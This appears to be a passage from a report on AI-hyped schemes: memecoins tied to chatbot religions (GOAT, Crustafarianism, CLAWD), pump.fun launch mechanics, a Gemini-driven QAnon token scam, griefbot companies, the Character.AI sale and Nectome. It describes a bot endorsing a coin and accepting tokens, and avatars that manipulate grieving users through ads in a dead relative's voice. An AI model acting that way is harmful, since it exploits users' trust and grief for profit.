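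There seems to be no official figure for how much people have lost to investments sold on false claims about AI. Adding up the totals in these cases wouldn't produce one, because they cover only schemes that the authorities caught. Any count would also depend on what the seller or the regulator called the product. In its complaint against Pinillo, the CFTC describes a "bot" and never mentions AI, so a tally of AI frauds could leave Solanofi out.

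## GOAT and Crustafarianism: tokens attached to AI-made religions

Unlike Brent Kovar's supercomputer, the AI behind the cryptocurrency Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) was real. It was a chatbot that posted on X about an obscene joke religion. GOAT is a memecoin, a token with no claim on earnings or assets, whose price depends only on attention. Its market value peaked at $1.3 billion in November 2024. Many buyers of such coins know the religion is a joke, and nobody guarantees them a return, so it is harder to say whether anyone has cheated them.

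### How a chatbot's joke became a billion-dollar coin

The AI researcher Andy Ayrey had two chatbots talk to each other, and they came up with a religion based on "goatse", a notorious obscene photograph from the early web. In July 2024 he decided to train a model on his own chats, so that a copy of himself could talk endlessly with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Pirate Wires, a coding error filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused him something, such as memes about goatse. The resulting model behaved like a nihilistic, attention-seeking teenager. Ayrey called it Truth Terminal and gave it an account on X, where it preached the "Gospel of Goatse".

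The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across the bot and sent it a $50,000 grant in Bitcoin. The bot had also pitched him a token that only people who engaged with its posts enough could buy. The Defiant reported that users then began replying to the bot in bulk, hoping to qualify, so it had an audience of speculators before any token existed.

On October 10, 2024, somebody launched GOAT on pump.fun, a website for creating tokens. Rumors spread that the bot had made the coin itself with money from Andreessen's firm. Three days later Ayrey denied this in a post quoted by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. He wrote that someone else had made the coin and tagged the bot, "which then endorsed it". *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) also attributes the coin to an anonymous developer.

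Traders coaxed a wallet address out of the bot and sent it nearly two million GOAT tokens, according to Blockworks. At the record price of $1.36, those tokens were worth up to $2.7 million. Such a gift costs very little when a coin is new, and it gives whoever runs the account a reason to keep talking about the coin.

Ayrey's role makes it hard to call the endorsement the bot's own. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said that he selects among the branches of text the model produces. He did not say whether he had selected the posts about GOAT. He seemed uneasy about the trade, and remarked that "a lot of people" were making money from the output of what was basically a baby.

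GOAT's market value had dropped to $510 million by December 19, 2024 (Fortune, 2024). On September 25, 2026, it was $19.49 million (Walen, 2026, *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)*), about 98.5% below its peak. Someone who bought $1,000 worth at the record price would have had about $14 left at the price on CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* page. The page lists about 76,000 holders.

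There was also a Leilan coin, which speculators had created by late 2024, according to Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025). Researchers had noticed that an odd string of text could make some GPT models write about Leilan, a character from a Japanese video game, as a mother goddess. In the same article, Beth Singler, who studies AI and religion at the University of Zurich, notes that movements that once took centuries to develop can now grow overnight through social media and cryptocurrency markets.

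### Lobster scripture on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. These agents are programs that can post and carry out tasks on their owners' behalf. Humans were only supposed to watch. Many of the agents ran on an open-source assistant originally called Clawdbot, whose users had a running joke about lobsters.

On January 30 an X user called rk announced that his agent had founded a religion, Crustafarianism, while he slept. He said he woke up to 43 prophets, while ForkLog reported 64. The agents' "Living Scripture" had 112 verses, and the religion had five tenets, including "Memory is sacred" and "The shell is mutable". The latter compares an agent shedding old code or memories to a lobster shedding its shell to grow. Two coins named for the religion, CRUST and MEMEOTHY, soon passed $3 million in market value. An unofficial MOLTBOOK coin passed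 $100 million before its price fell.

The idea that machines had invented a faith on their own made these coins more exciting, but several research teams found more human involvement than early headlines suggested. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners write detailed instructions, while others leave a lot open. Humans also got around Moltbook's checks to run spam campaigns. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access key could post as a registered agent. It also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

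Crustafarianism did not spread well among the agents either. One post included an instruction to "carry the Clawspel" to other networks and a command for installing the religion. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found fewer than ten posts by other agents that repeated the instruction, and suggests that curious humans may have done some of the spreading. These findings don't show what rk had told his agent to do, and his own account is the main evidence that it acted unprompted.

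Tokens were part of Moltbook from early on. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranked agents by how often they connected others that would not otherwise have been linked. The top-ranked agents included one that offered to help others launch tokens and one that gave tips in a token called MOLT.

### The coin that used Clawdbot's name

The CLAWD coin, which appeared on the Solana blockchain in early 2026, traded on the popularity of Clawdbot rather than on a religion. Clawdbot's developer, Peter Steinberger, had nothing to do with the coin. When a trademark problem forced him to rename the project Moltbot, cryptocurrency promoters took some of its old account names. They used the accounts to sell tokens as if they spoke for the project, according to BrokersView's *Riding the AI Hype into a Rug Pull*.

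CLAWD's market value peaked at $16 million and had already halved to about $8 million when Steinberger announced that he had never issued a coin and never would. "Any project that lists me as coin owner is a SCAM," he wrote. CLAWD then fell below $800,000. People who sold before the announcement did much better than those who held on because they still believed he was connected to the coin.

### How a memecoin launch works

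On pump.fun a creator picks a name and a picture and pays a few dollars, and the site's software issues one billion tokens. The creator can buy some of them before anyone else has heard of the coin. He can also spread his purchases over many wallets, which makes it harder for later buyers to see how much he holds. To get attention, he can then hire influencers, tag a famous chatbot or, as with CLAWD, use somebody else's name.

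Buyers don't have to find a seller, because a program sells tokens from a pool and buys them back. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) describes its pricing rule. With *x* SOL (Solana's currency) and *y* tokens in the formula, the next token costs *x*/*y* SOL, and each trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged. The formula starts with 1,073 million tokens and 30 imaginary SOL, which are there only to give the first token a price.

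Suppose an insider buys first, with 10 SOL. Late buyers then put in 20 SOL between them, and the insider sells everything. Leaving out fees, the pool goes through these stages:

| Step | SOL in the formula | Tokens in the formula (millions) | Price per million tokens (SOL) | Real SOL in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 | 1,073 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Insider buys with 10 SOL | 40 | 804.75 | 0.050 | 10 |
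| Late buyers put in 20 SOL | 60 | 536.5 | 0.112 | 30 |
| Insider sells everything | 40 | 804.75 | 0.050 | 10 |

The insider and the late buyers each got 268.25 million tokens, but the late buyers paid twice as much. At the highest price, each side's tokens appeared to be worth 30 SOL, or 60 in total, while the pool held only 30 real SOL. The insider sold first and took out 20 SOL, doubling his money. If the late buyers all sold afterwards, they would get the remaining 10 SOL, half of what they paid.

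Unlike INDXcoin's exchange, this program always buys the token, but it lowers its price after each sale, so a holder can nearly always sell, though possibly for very little.

A rug pull is a launch whose insiders sell out or withdraw the liquidity and leave buyers with nothing. Pump.fun does not let creators withdraw the pool, so a rug pull there has to be done by selling, as in the example. Creators also earn from other people's trades. In September 2025 the site charged 1.25% of each trade and passed 0.3% of the trade's value to the creator. Some creators issued more than 2,000 coins that month.

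Once buyers have put in 85 real SOL, the coin "graduates" to an ordinary automated exchange. Its market value, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, is then about 411 SOL for the billion tokens, nearly five times the SOL in the pool. MOLTBOOK's $100 million market value therefore does not mean that buyers had spent $100 million, or that holders could have taken out anything close to that.

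### How many coins fail, and who profits

Marino and colleagues followed all 655,770 tokens created on pump.fun in September 2025 and found that 4,338 graduated, or about one in 150. Half of those graduated within 4.4 minutes, which leaves someone reading about a new coin very little time to decide whether to buy.

The researchers also worked out whether it pays to buy a coin that is already rising and hold it until graduation. Because *x* × *y* stays fixed, the price is proportional to *x*². A buyer who enters at *x* and sells at graduation, when *x* reaches 115 (the 85 real SOL and the 30 imaginary ones), multiplies his money by (115/*x*)². If he loses everything when the coin fails, he breaks even only if its chance of graduating is at least

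(*x*/115)².

At *x* = 50 he needs a 19% chance of graduation, but only 10% of the coins that got that far graduated. At *x* = 100 he needs 76%, and 64% graduated. Treating every failure as a total loss overstates his losses, since he could sell on the way down, but the calculation also leaves out fees.

A year later, pump.fun's graduation rate looked slightly higher. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 200,443 launches over 88 hours in late September 2026. Among those with complete records, 2.8% graduated, but 53% never held more than 1 SOL. The quarter of launches without complete records were mostly coins with no observed buyers.

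Gafarov also searched for wallets that repeatedly bought the same new coins together. In coins where at least two such wallets appeared, the group gained an average of 0.21 SOL, while late buyers lost 2.34 SOL. Other early wallets that bought at similar times and in similar amounts gained only 0.04 SOL, so coordination seems to help a little. Most of the late buyers' losses went to other early buyers, the creators and fees.

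The largest team he found had 126 wallets and joined about 95 launches an hour. Its first wallet typically bought two seconds after a coin appeared. Over the 88 hours the team gained 1,629 SOL, though it made money on only 44% of its coins.

Copying these teams doesn't work. Gafarov simulated a trader who buys as soon as a team becomes detectable. The trader lost money under all 32 combinations of settings tested and did no better than picking coins at random. By the time anyone can spot the team, its purchases have already raised the price.

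Every trade on the blockchain is public, but the identities of the people behind the wallets are not. In Marino and colleagues' data, the highest-earning wallet made 1,793 sales and no purchases in a month, taking in 9,373 SOL, almost $1.9 million at their exchange rate. Marino and colleagues suspect that such wallets sell tokens first gathered in other wallets. Gafarov does not call any of his groups manipulators, because intent can't be determined from trading records.

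Neither study looked specifically at AI religions, and GOAT did far better than almost every coin they covered. It still followed the same pattern, in which people who bought early could sell at a large profit to people who heard about the coin later.

### AI-written prophecy for conspiracy believers

Evidence of intent is much better in a case that the security company Trend Micro uncovered in 2026. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who had run a Telegram channel since February 2021 while posing as an American patriot. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers and targeted followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory built on cryptic messages from "Q", supposedly a government insider.

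From September 2025 the operator used AI to produce the channel's content, having Google's Gemini rewrite ordinary news as Q-style prophecy. It presented a report on talks with Iran, for example, as proof that the "control matrix" was collapsing. Many of his readers already believed that military "White Hats" were secretly preparing a reset of the world's money that would run on quantum computers.

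In April 2026 the operator added a chatbot that posed as a terminal of this future system. Users got three questions a day and could earn more questions and military-sounding ranks by recruiting others. Those who recruited fifty people got the top rank, "Q-Prime", and unlimited questions. He also announced a sale of a token called HYPE.

His private messages leave little doubt about his motives. The records refer to subscribers as "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to fool. He asked the AI how much he could make from one "pump-and-dump" cycle, in which insiders talk up a price and then sell, once the chatbot had 5,000 active users. A prosecutor would want messages like these under the sincerity test, though here the false identity would probably be enough.

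AI let the HYPE scheme's operator do the work of a small team by himself, but it didn't get his readers to buy the token. Trend Micro's analysis of the blockchain found that the scheme had brought in no meaningful money before it was disrupted. The operator did empty at least one subscriber's cryptocurrency wallets, and he had offered subscribers a fake wallet program that gave him control of their computers. The chatbot wasn't working when the researchers examined it.

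### Are these coins frauds?

CLAWD is the easiest case to judge because its promoters lied about a present fact. They pretended to represent a real software project, and the token's price collapsed when the developer denied it. This was a lie regardless of what buyers thought of memecoins in general. Nobody seems to have been charged, so the fraud is apparent rather than proven.

GOAT is much harder to call a fraud. Its buyers only had to believe that other people would pay more for the coin, not that the gospel was true, and for a while other people did pay more. Ayrey said publicly that he had not made the coin and that Truth Terminal was not a cryptocurrency project. There is no sign that he has been charged, and none of his known statements about the coin were false.

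The best argument for these coins is that adults may gamble on a joke if they want to. Somebody who spends $20 on CRUST because lobster scripture is funny gets about as much as he would from a lottery ticket. But a lottery publishes its odds and doesn't let the organizers draw first. A memecoin buyer may understand the joke and still not know that one person controls a quarter of the tokens through 40 wallets. A promoter who says he holds none, or that he won't sell, and then sells has lied about something that affects the price. If he keeps quiet about his holdings, it may be exploitation without being fraud.

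The claim that an AI acted alone can also mislead buyers. It was a large part of the appeal of both GOAT and the Moltbook coins, and buyers could not check it. A promoter who secretly wrote an agent's prophecies and sold a coin by claiming that the agent acted independently would be lying about a matter of fact, even if everyone knew that the religion was silly. Researchers have shown that people could secretly write for agents on Moltbook, but not that the creators of CRUST or MEMEOTHY did so.

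### What the SEC's staff said about memecoins

American securities law would normally require a seller to disclose this kind of information, but SEC staff do not think the law covers typical memecoins. In a statement on February 27, 2025, staff in the Division of Corporation Finance compared these memecoins to collectibles. They reasoned that people buy them for entertainment and to take part in an online community, and that their price depends on speculation, not on a promoter's work with pooled money. In their view, typical memecoins therefore fail the Howey test, so creators do not have to register them and federal securities law does not protect buyers.

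Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the definition was vague and that people issue these coins to make money. She had a point, since most people who bought GOAT at $1 were probably hoping to sell it for more. But they were counting on other speculators to push up the price, and those speculators were not running a business together.

The statement isn't binding, and it doesn't protect a seller who calls something a memecoin to avoid the law. CLAWD's buyers could argue that they were relying on the work of a software developer, even though he had nothing to do with the coin. The staff also noted that other federal and state laws against fraud still apply. In November 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, likewise said he did not consider "digital collectibles", including tokens based on internet memes, to be securities. In August 2026 the agency proposed formal rules on crypto assets.

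## Intellitar and its successors: digital copies of the dead

In 2010, Intellitar, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, began selling a service called "Virtual Eternity". For $25 a month, customers got an animated likeness of themselves that was meant to talk to their great-great-grandchildren after they died. In 2012, when most of its customers were presumably still alive, the company shut the service down.

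Intellitar's successors sell chatbots or video avatars that imitate a person who has died. Most of these companies delivered a working product, and no court seems to have found any of them guilty of fraud. But they advertised avatars that would last forever, and several of the companies have already failed.

### Virtual Eternity, 2010 to 2012

Customers uploaded a photograph, took a personality test and recorded a voice sample. They then supplied stories, memories and photos to train the avatar's "brain", an AI engine made by the Los Angeles company Cognitive Code. "We want to give users the gift of immortality," chief executive Don Davidson told reporters, according to Splinter's *This start-up promised 10,000 people eternal digital life—then it died*.

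Davidson showed the press an avatar of himself, and quite a few of the journalists who interviewed it found it creepy. He says others thought it was fantastic, and that a couple of terminally ill customers used the service to record what they wanted people to remember. Nobody seems to have tested how closely the avatars resembled their owners.

About 10,000 people signed up. Davidson blames the closure on a legal dispute, not a lack of demand. Intellitar sued Cognitive Code for breach of contract in 2011, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and realized it might need millions more. It settled and agreed to stop using the technology behind the avatars.

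Customers got 90 days' notice. Even someone who had spent two years telling his avatar stories could only download what he had uploaded, as a text or Excel file. They could not export the avatars because the settlement covered the engine that ran them. Splinter reports that some customers were angry and others wrote to Davidson to say they were sorry. Nothing suggests that he set out to cheat them, but his promise of eternity depended on a contract with a supplier.

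### The companies that followed

Eternime, a start-up with roots at MIT, invited people in 2014 to become "virtually immortal". It was still in beta a year later. Many people joined its waiting list, but it seems never to have opened to the public and has since disappeared.

The California company StoryFile got further. It filmed people, including the *Star Trek* actor William Shatner, answering questions, and its software picked the clip that best matched a viewer's question (Fortune, 2024). StoryFile raised $9.5 million but never got its next round of investment, and in 2024 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. It owed between $1 million and $10 million. These figures come from 小金牙's *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (roughly, "Using AI to 'revive' family doesn't look like a good business"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site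 Huxiu.

HereAfter AI grew out of a "Dadbot" that its founder, James Vlahos, made from recordings of his dying father. The company charged $3.99 to $7.99 a month, or a one-time fee of $199.99. In July 2026 it announced on its website that it was closing and told customers to email if they wanted their recordings.

In *Synthetic afterlives*, published nine months before HereAfter closed, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tried out HereAfter and three other services, Almaya, Séance AI and You, Only Virtual. Another company, Eternos, took two months to build an interactive AI version of its first client, the entrepreneur Michael Bommer. It has since renamed itself Uare.ai, and in November 2025 it announced $10.3 million in new funding. It now mainly targets living professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI double.

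### How a copy is made, and why it is not the person

HereAfter and StoryFile retrieved recordings, so a granddaughter who asked about the war would hear what her grandfather had said about it. If he had never mentioned the war, the software had no recording to play.

Newer services generate fresh answers with a language model. The company trains the model further on the dead person's emails or text messages, or includes them in the instructions the model receives with each conversation. The model then predicts a reply in that person's style. A second program can read the reply aloud in a cloned voice, and a third can move the lips in a photograph.

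Making a digital copy of a dead person takes surprisingly little material. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues asked 16 bereaved people to briefly describe someone they had lost, including the person's character and way of speaking. A researcher gave each description to GPT-4, told it to answer as that person, and copied its replies into a chat window. The researchers had expected to edit the replies heavily but needed to change very little. Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate.

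The model's only information about the grandmother was a few sentences her grandchild had written, so any other detail it generated about her was a guess. Much of the likeness came from the grandchild, who remembered how she talked and could fill in what was missing.

More data would only produce a better imitation. Davidson's avatar existed while he was alive, and he went on to a job at a real estate software company after its servers went off in 2012, so the avatar could not have been him.

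People who hope for mind uploading, the recreation of a mind from a brain scan, reply that a sufficiently detailed copy would be the same person. Philosophers disagree about that, but the dispute has little bearing on these services. The services don't scan brains, and they don't preserve brains for later revival, as the company Nectome proposes to do. In *Upload*, a chapter on the television comedy of that name, Bhargava describes what the trade offers as "symbolic immortality" and notes that nobody yet understands how consciousness arises or how it could be transferred.

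### What the advertising promised and what the terms said

On its page in Apple's app store, HereAfter asked, "What if there was one place where all of your memories could live forever?" It said customers would "always hear" the voices of people they loved. The headline of Clarke's 2025 Observer article, *You and I are gonna live for ever ... as avatars, at least*, is a joke that the industry's slogans invite.

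HereAfter AI's list of frequently asked questions, *How does HereAfter work?*, was worded more carefully. It said that HereAfter planned "to be around for a long time", but that if it had to shut down, every customer would get the chance to download the recordings. The closing notice suggests that the company meant to keep this modest promise. As at Intellitar, customers could recover what they had put in but not the conversation they had paid for. A court would probably not treat the app-store line as a binding promise either, since it was only a question.

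The company told buyers who made the single payment that they would "never pay again", but paying up front meant taking on the risk that the company would fail. Somebody who paid $199.99 in May 2025 got about 14 months of service before the closure was reported. The same 14 months would have cost about $112 at the highest monthly price, and a subscriber could have left at any time.

A company that sells permanent service for one payment also has to keep funding it. If HereAfter had put the whole $199.99 aside at 4% interest, it would have had $8 a year to spend on keeping that customer's memories online. Otherwise it would have needed new customers to pay for the old ones, much as a Ponzi scheme does, though HereAfter promised no profits and nobody has accused it of running one. Many American states require cemeteries to put part of the price of a grave into a fund for its upkeep, but sellers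 of avatars don't seem to face any such rule.

### How a company can exploit a grieving customer

HereAfter's terms were fairly generous. It offered a 14-day trial, let relatives listen for free, and accepted cancellations by email. Even so, interactive access lasted only as long as somebody paid, and the company suggested that a family member might take over the payments if a customer could no longer afford them.

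A widow who can't export her husband's avatar can't switch to a competitor when the price rises, as most subscribers can, so the company can charge her as much as she can bear to pay. Canceling may also feel like silencing him. In *Upload*, the avatars of poorer customers freeze when they use up their monthly data and stay frozen until somebody pays.

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, two Cambridge researchers, used three invented companies to explore these dangers in a 2024 paper on "griefbots". In the first scenario, a woman uploads her dead grandmother's messages to an app called MaNana. She enjoys talking to it until a free premium trial ends and the app starts inserting advertisements into the conversation, recommending a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. She comes to feel she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to say a proper goodbye, but the app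 gives her no way to do so.

In the second, a dying mother leaves an avatar for her eight-year-old son. It comforts him at first, but then starts to talk as though they will soon meet in person. In the third, an old man secretly pays for 20 years of a service called Stay, which contacts his two adult children after his death. One ignores it and gets a barrage of emails in their father's voice. The other talks to it, becomes exhausted, and feels guilty about wanting to stop. Neither can suspend the avatar without breaking the agreement their father signed.

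None of this requires a false statement. The woman knows that MaNana is a program, and its terms could fully disclose the advertisements. They work on her because a recommendation from a simulation of her grandmother influences her more than a banner ad would. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend age limits, consent from both the dead person and the people who will talk to the avatar, and a dignified way to retire it, perhaps with a digital funeral.

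A subscription also gives the company a reason to prolong grief. 小金牙 quotes a user called Anthony, who had become less inclined to renew because he felt he could slowly let go. This was good for him but lost the company a sale. Therapists face the same conflict of interest, but they answer to licensing boards.

### What bereaved users say

Hard evidence about users is scarce. Manning and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had observed people trying such systems. Each of their 16 participants spent about 20 minutes with a chatbot that spoke as the dead person and another 20 with one that spoke about the person, like a family archivist.

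Participants found the first version more vivid. It gave some of them a comforting sense of presence, though it could also be unsettling. The archivist helped some participants reflect but seemed detached to others, and participants often still talked to it as if it were their relative. Most described emotional benefits but, in the same interviews, worried that continued use might make it harder to recover.

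The study can't show whether the participants were right to worry. They had all volunteered, paid nothing, and waited more than a minute for most replies, with a researcher on camera. Ten of the 16 chose a grandparent, and nobody chose a spouse or a child, though dependence seems most likely after those losses. The comfort they reported was real, but they used each version only once.

### Five hundred years for $1 million

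*Throw Away the Urn!* (2026), a press release issued in July by Veterans First for America, proposes to record a person's movements and reflexes with a suit of 40 sensors and load the resulting "Digital DNA" into a humanoid robot. The listed prices for this "practical immortality" are $300,000 for 100 years, $600,000 for 250 years, and $1 million for 500 years, all far above anything HereAfter charged.

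Ten days later the group issued a second release, *Q-Men AGI Robots* (2026), which added cheaper licenses starting at $50,000 for ten years. In the same release, the group conceded that the technology "doesn't yet exist in fully verified form" and that capturing a person in software that lasts for centuries is unproven science.

The same release presents immortality as an investment. The robot would keep working after its owner's death and pay its wages into the family trust. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, the release projects total earnings of about $180 quadrillion over 500 years, more than a thousand times the world's current annual output. The calculation assumes the robot works around the clock, or 4.38 times the hours of a person who works 2,000 hours a year. At a constant wage, it would earn $219,000 a year, or about $110 million over five centuries. To reach $180 quadrillion,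 wages would have to grow by roughly 5% a year for all 500 years.

Both releases cite official-sounding credentials, including a registered clinical trial and a patent application. Neither is evidence that the robot works, because sponsors register trials themselves and the patent office does not examine provisional applications like this one. Veterans Recovery Network, which manages the trial, is a registered charity. The prices are proposals, and nobody is known to have paid them. No authority seems to have accused either group of wrongdoing.

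### When the company is sold

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play companions and fictional characters, and users have told these chatbots a great deal about themselves. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of the platform, with a bid of over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, and the sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The user data has not changed hands yet, but it may soon, as a court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

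Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer of users' chats. Officials from 39 states and Washington, D.C., set nine conditions for handling the data, but the draft contract that the company filed in early November included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The promises about privacy and consent in the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16, when its bid was still $10 million, came from Character.AI, not the buyer, and were to lapse when the sale closed. The signed contract also called for a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

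The company says that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", and that the chats have to move so people can keep their characters and histories. HereAfter's customers lost their conversations because nobody took over the service, which supports the company's argument. The company does not plan to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

HereAfter had answered "Nope. Never." to the question of whether it would sell customers' information. Such a promise does not rule out a sale in an American bankruptcy, because a judge can approve one that breaks the company's privacy policy, after appointing an ombudsman to advise on it.

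## Nectome and the Chatsworth failure: paying now for revival later

HereAfter's customers could at least download their recordings when the company closed. Customers of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology will revive them, have no such fallback, because a body that thaws decomposes. This happened in the 1970s to nine bodies in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, a neighborhood of Los Angeles. Nectome, a start-up near Portland, Oregon, now sells a newer kind of preservation, partly to people who expect AI to transform the world within their lifetimes. Its business is lawful, and no authority seems to have accused it of fraud, but even its supporters disagree about how much its evidence proves.

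### Why the bodies at Chatsworth thawed

Robert Nelson, a television repairman, led the Cryonics Society of California. In 1967 he helped freeze James Bedford, a retired psychology professor and the first person to be cryonically preserved. Nelson then took in more bodies, including those of people who had left little or no money, and from 1970 he kept them in an underground vault at Chatsworth. The bodies needed regular top-ups of liquid nitrogen for as long as they stayed there. Nelson relied on relatives' payments, donations and his own money. At one point he put four bodies into a capsule built for one.

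The money ran out and the bodies thawed. Nelson did not tell the families, and relatives who later sued him said he had assured them that the bodies were still frozen. In 1981 a jury awarded them close to $1 million against Nelson and a mortician who worked with him. Nelson maintained that he was an unpaid volunteer who had run out of money, which may well be true but doesn't excuse hiding the failure from the families.

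Bedford is still frozen, at the Arizona nonprofit Alcor. His family took his body from Nelson's group soon after the freezing and paid for its care elsewhere.

A cryonics customer is dead by the time the company has to keep its promise. He can't inspect the tank, complain or move to a competitor, so he depends on relatives, who may stop paying, lose touch or die. The obligation also has no end date. If storage costs *c* a year and invested money earns a return of *r* above inflation, a single payment must be at least *c*/*r* to cover storage forever. At $300 a year and a 3% return, that is $10,000. Nelson had no adequate fund.

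### Nectome's first launch

Aurelia Song and Michael McCanna, who had both studied at MIT, founded Nectome around 2016. In early 2018 it was taking refundable deposits of $10,000 for a service it did not yet sell. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018) put the total at more than $200,000. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid a deposit and told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his brain would be "uploaded to the cloud."

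The same magazine reported that the procedure would kill the customer, and the MIT Media Lab then ended its subcontract with Nectome. The lab said neuroscientists could not yet tell whether any method preserves all the molecules that matter for memory. Song later said that only 30 "early supporters" had paid and that the company had promised them nothing, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* (2019).

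### How the method works

Traditional cryonics replaces much of the brain's water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that prevent ice, and stores the body in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. The cryoprotectants draw water out of the neurons and distort them. Nectome first pumps the fixative glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. Glutaraldehyde binds neighboring proteins together within seconds and holds the cells' structure in place. Technicians then add cryoprotectant slowly and store the body at −32°C, which an ordinary industrial freezer can reach. Nectome says a fixed body also keeps for weeks at room temperature, long enough for an open-casket funeral.

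The fixative has to reach the brain before its small blood vessels close up, which starts within minutes of the heart stopping. *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), the post that relaunched the company, sets a limit of 12 minutes. A surgical team can't count on being ready that soon after a natural death. Clients therefore have to be terminally ill, travel to Oregon and schedule their deaths under the state's aid-in-dying law, which lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to patients with less than six months to live.

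### Five pigs and no human patients

Nectome's main evidence for the current method is a study of five pigs, released in March 2026. The first two preservations failed because the team placed tubes incorrectly. The other three worked. The last came after a gap of 14 minutes, which is the approximate length of the window according to the study. The researchers judged that they could trace each connection between neurons in the preserved brains back to the cells it came from.

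Outsiders have checked some of the work. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that sets standards for the field, gave Song a prize for a pig brain she had preserved earlier, though she had started that procedure before the animal died. Andrew Critch, who co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, later watched her preserve a rat and had an outside laboratory image randomly chosen slices. He judged the result excellent and recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome.

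A reader of *Less Dead* called the pig study a good proof of concept but thought Song had overclaimed, citing the tiny sample, the lack of published measurements and the company's interest in the result. Another reader asked for the strongest arguments that the method would not work. Nectome promised a thoughtful answer, but Song, who was busy in the lab, had not posted one after several reminders.

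The bigger uncertainty is whether results from pigs will carry over to patients. Max Harms (2026) points out in *Nectome* that the pigs were young and healthy and had not swallowed the drugs that an Oregon patient takes. Those drugs may take 50 minutes or longer to stop the heart, and the brain may run short of oxygen in the meantime. Harms thought it 45% likely that full preservation would prove impossible in at least a quarter of cases. Song's best human result so far came from a body donor, on whom she began the procedure about 90 minutes after his death. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, did not think the connections in the man's brain were traceable.

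All of this evidence concerns structure. Nobody has revived a preserved brain or read a memory out of one. Song's case that structure is enough rests partly on surgery in which doctors cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients wake up with their memories, so long-term memory can't depend on continuous electrical activity. Experiments in mice also suggest that the brain stores memories in the size of synapses, the junctions between neurons.

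This is a reasonable argument, and a method that preserves every synapse and nearly every protein may well preserve memories too. But Song goes further, writing that the company has evidence that "we preserve all the information that would be needed for revival." Nobody knows exactly what revival would require, so for now this claim is a prediction from theory.

### Uploading and the disputed fruit fly

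Fixation makes biological revival very difficult. Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, told readers that reversing it in a whole organ would probably take nanotechnology as advanced as that needed to repair the damage from ordinary cryonics. Many supporters hope for mind uploading instead. Technicians would cut the preserved brain into very thin slices, scan them with electron microscopes, and trace every neuron and connection. They would then have to work out how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning, and run the model on a computer.

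The scan alone would be enormous. Hayworth judged the prize-winning brains partly from images with a resolution of 8 nanometers. A human brain of about 1.2 liters, scanned at that resolution, would produce

(1.2 × 10⁻³ m³) / (8 × 10⁻⁹ m)³ ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ image points,

or about 2.3 billion terabytes at one byte per point.

Supporters point to a simulated fruit fly as a sign of progress. In early 2026 Eon Systems, a company that Song helped found and still advises, announced what it presented as an uploaded fly. Its model follows the wiring of a fly's brain but simplifies each neuron, which adds up incoming signals, gradually loses them, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Eon connected this model to a simulated body. The model set the body's general direction, and other software moved the legs.

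When readers challenged Song about the fruit fly upload, she wrote that it was partial, not full, and compared it to a person steering a character in a video game. Eon was less careful on its website, where it advertised "No hand-coded behaviors." One reader who investigated called this claim basically false, because the walking and grooming movements came from an existing set of programmed motions. Another noted that the simulated body could walk without any brain model attached.

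Song treats the fly as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate, since even crude neurons with the right wiring reproduced some fly behavior. One critic suggested a much better test: teach a living fly something difficult, upload it, and see whether the copy behaves the same way. Eon's demonstration did not involve a learned memory, but a Nectome client is paying mainly to keep memories.

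### Selling to people who expect a singularity

Song launched the sale on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. *Open Thread 425* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many of the same readers, carried an advertisement for it. The list price was $250,000. Until the end of April 2026, buyers could pay $100,000 in advance or buy a discount card for $20,000. The card took 10% off the list price immediately and another 9% for each year the buyer held it. After ten years, the buyer would owe nothing more and would have paid 92% less than the list price. A buyer who needed the procedure after five years would still owe $112,500.

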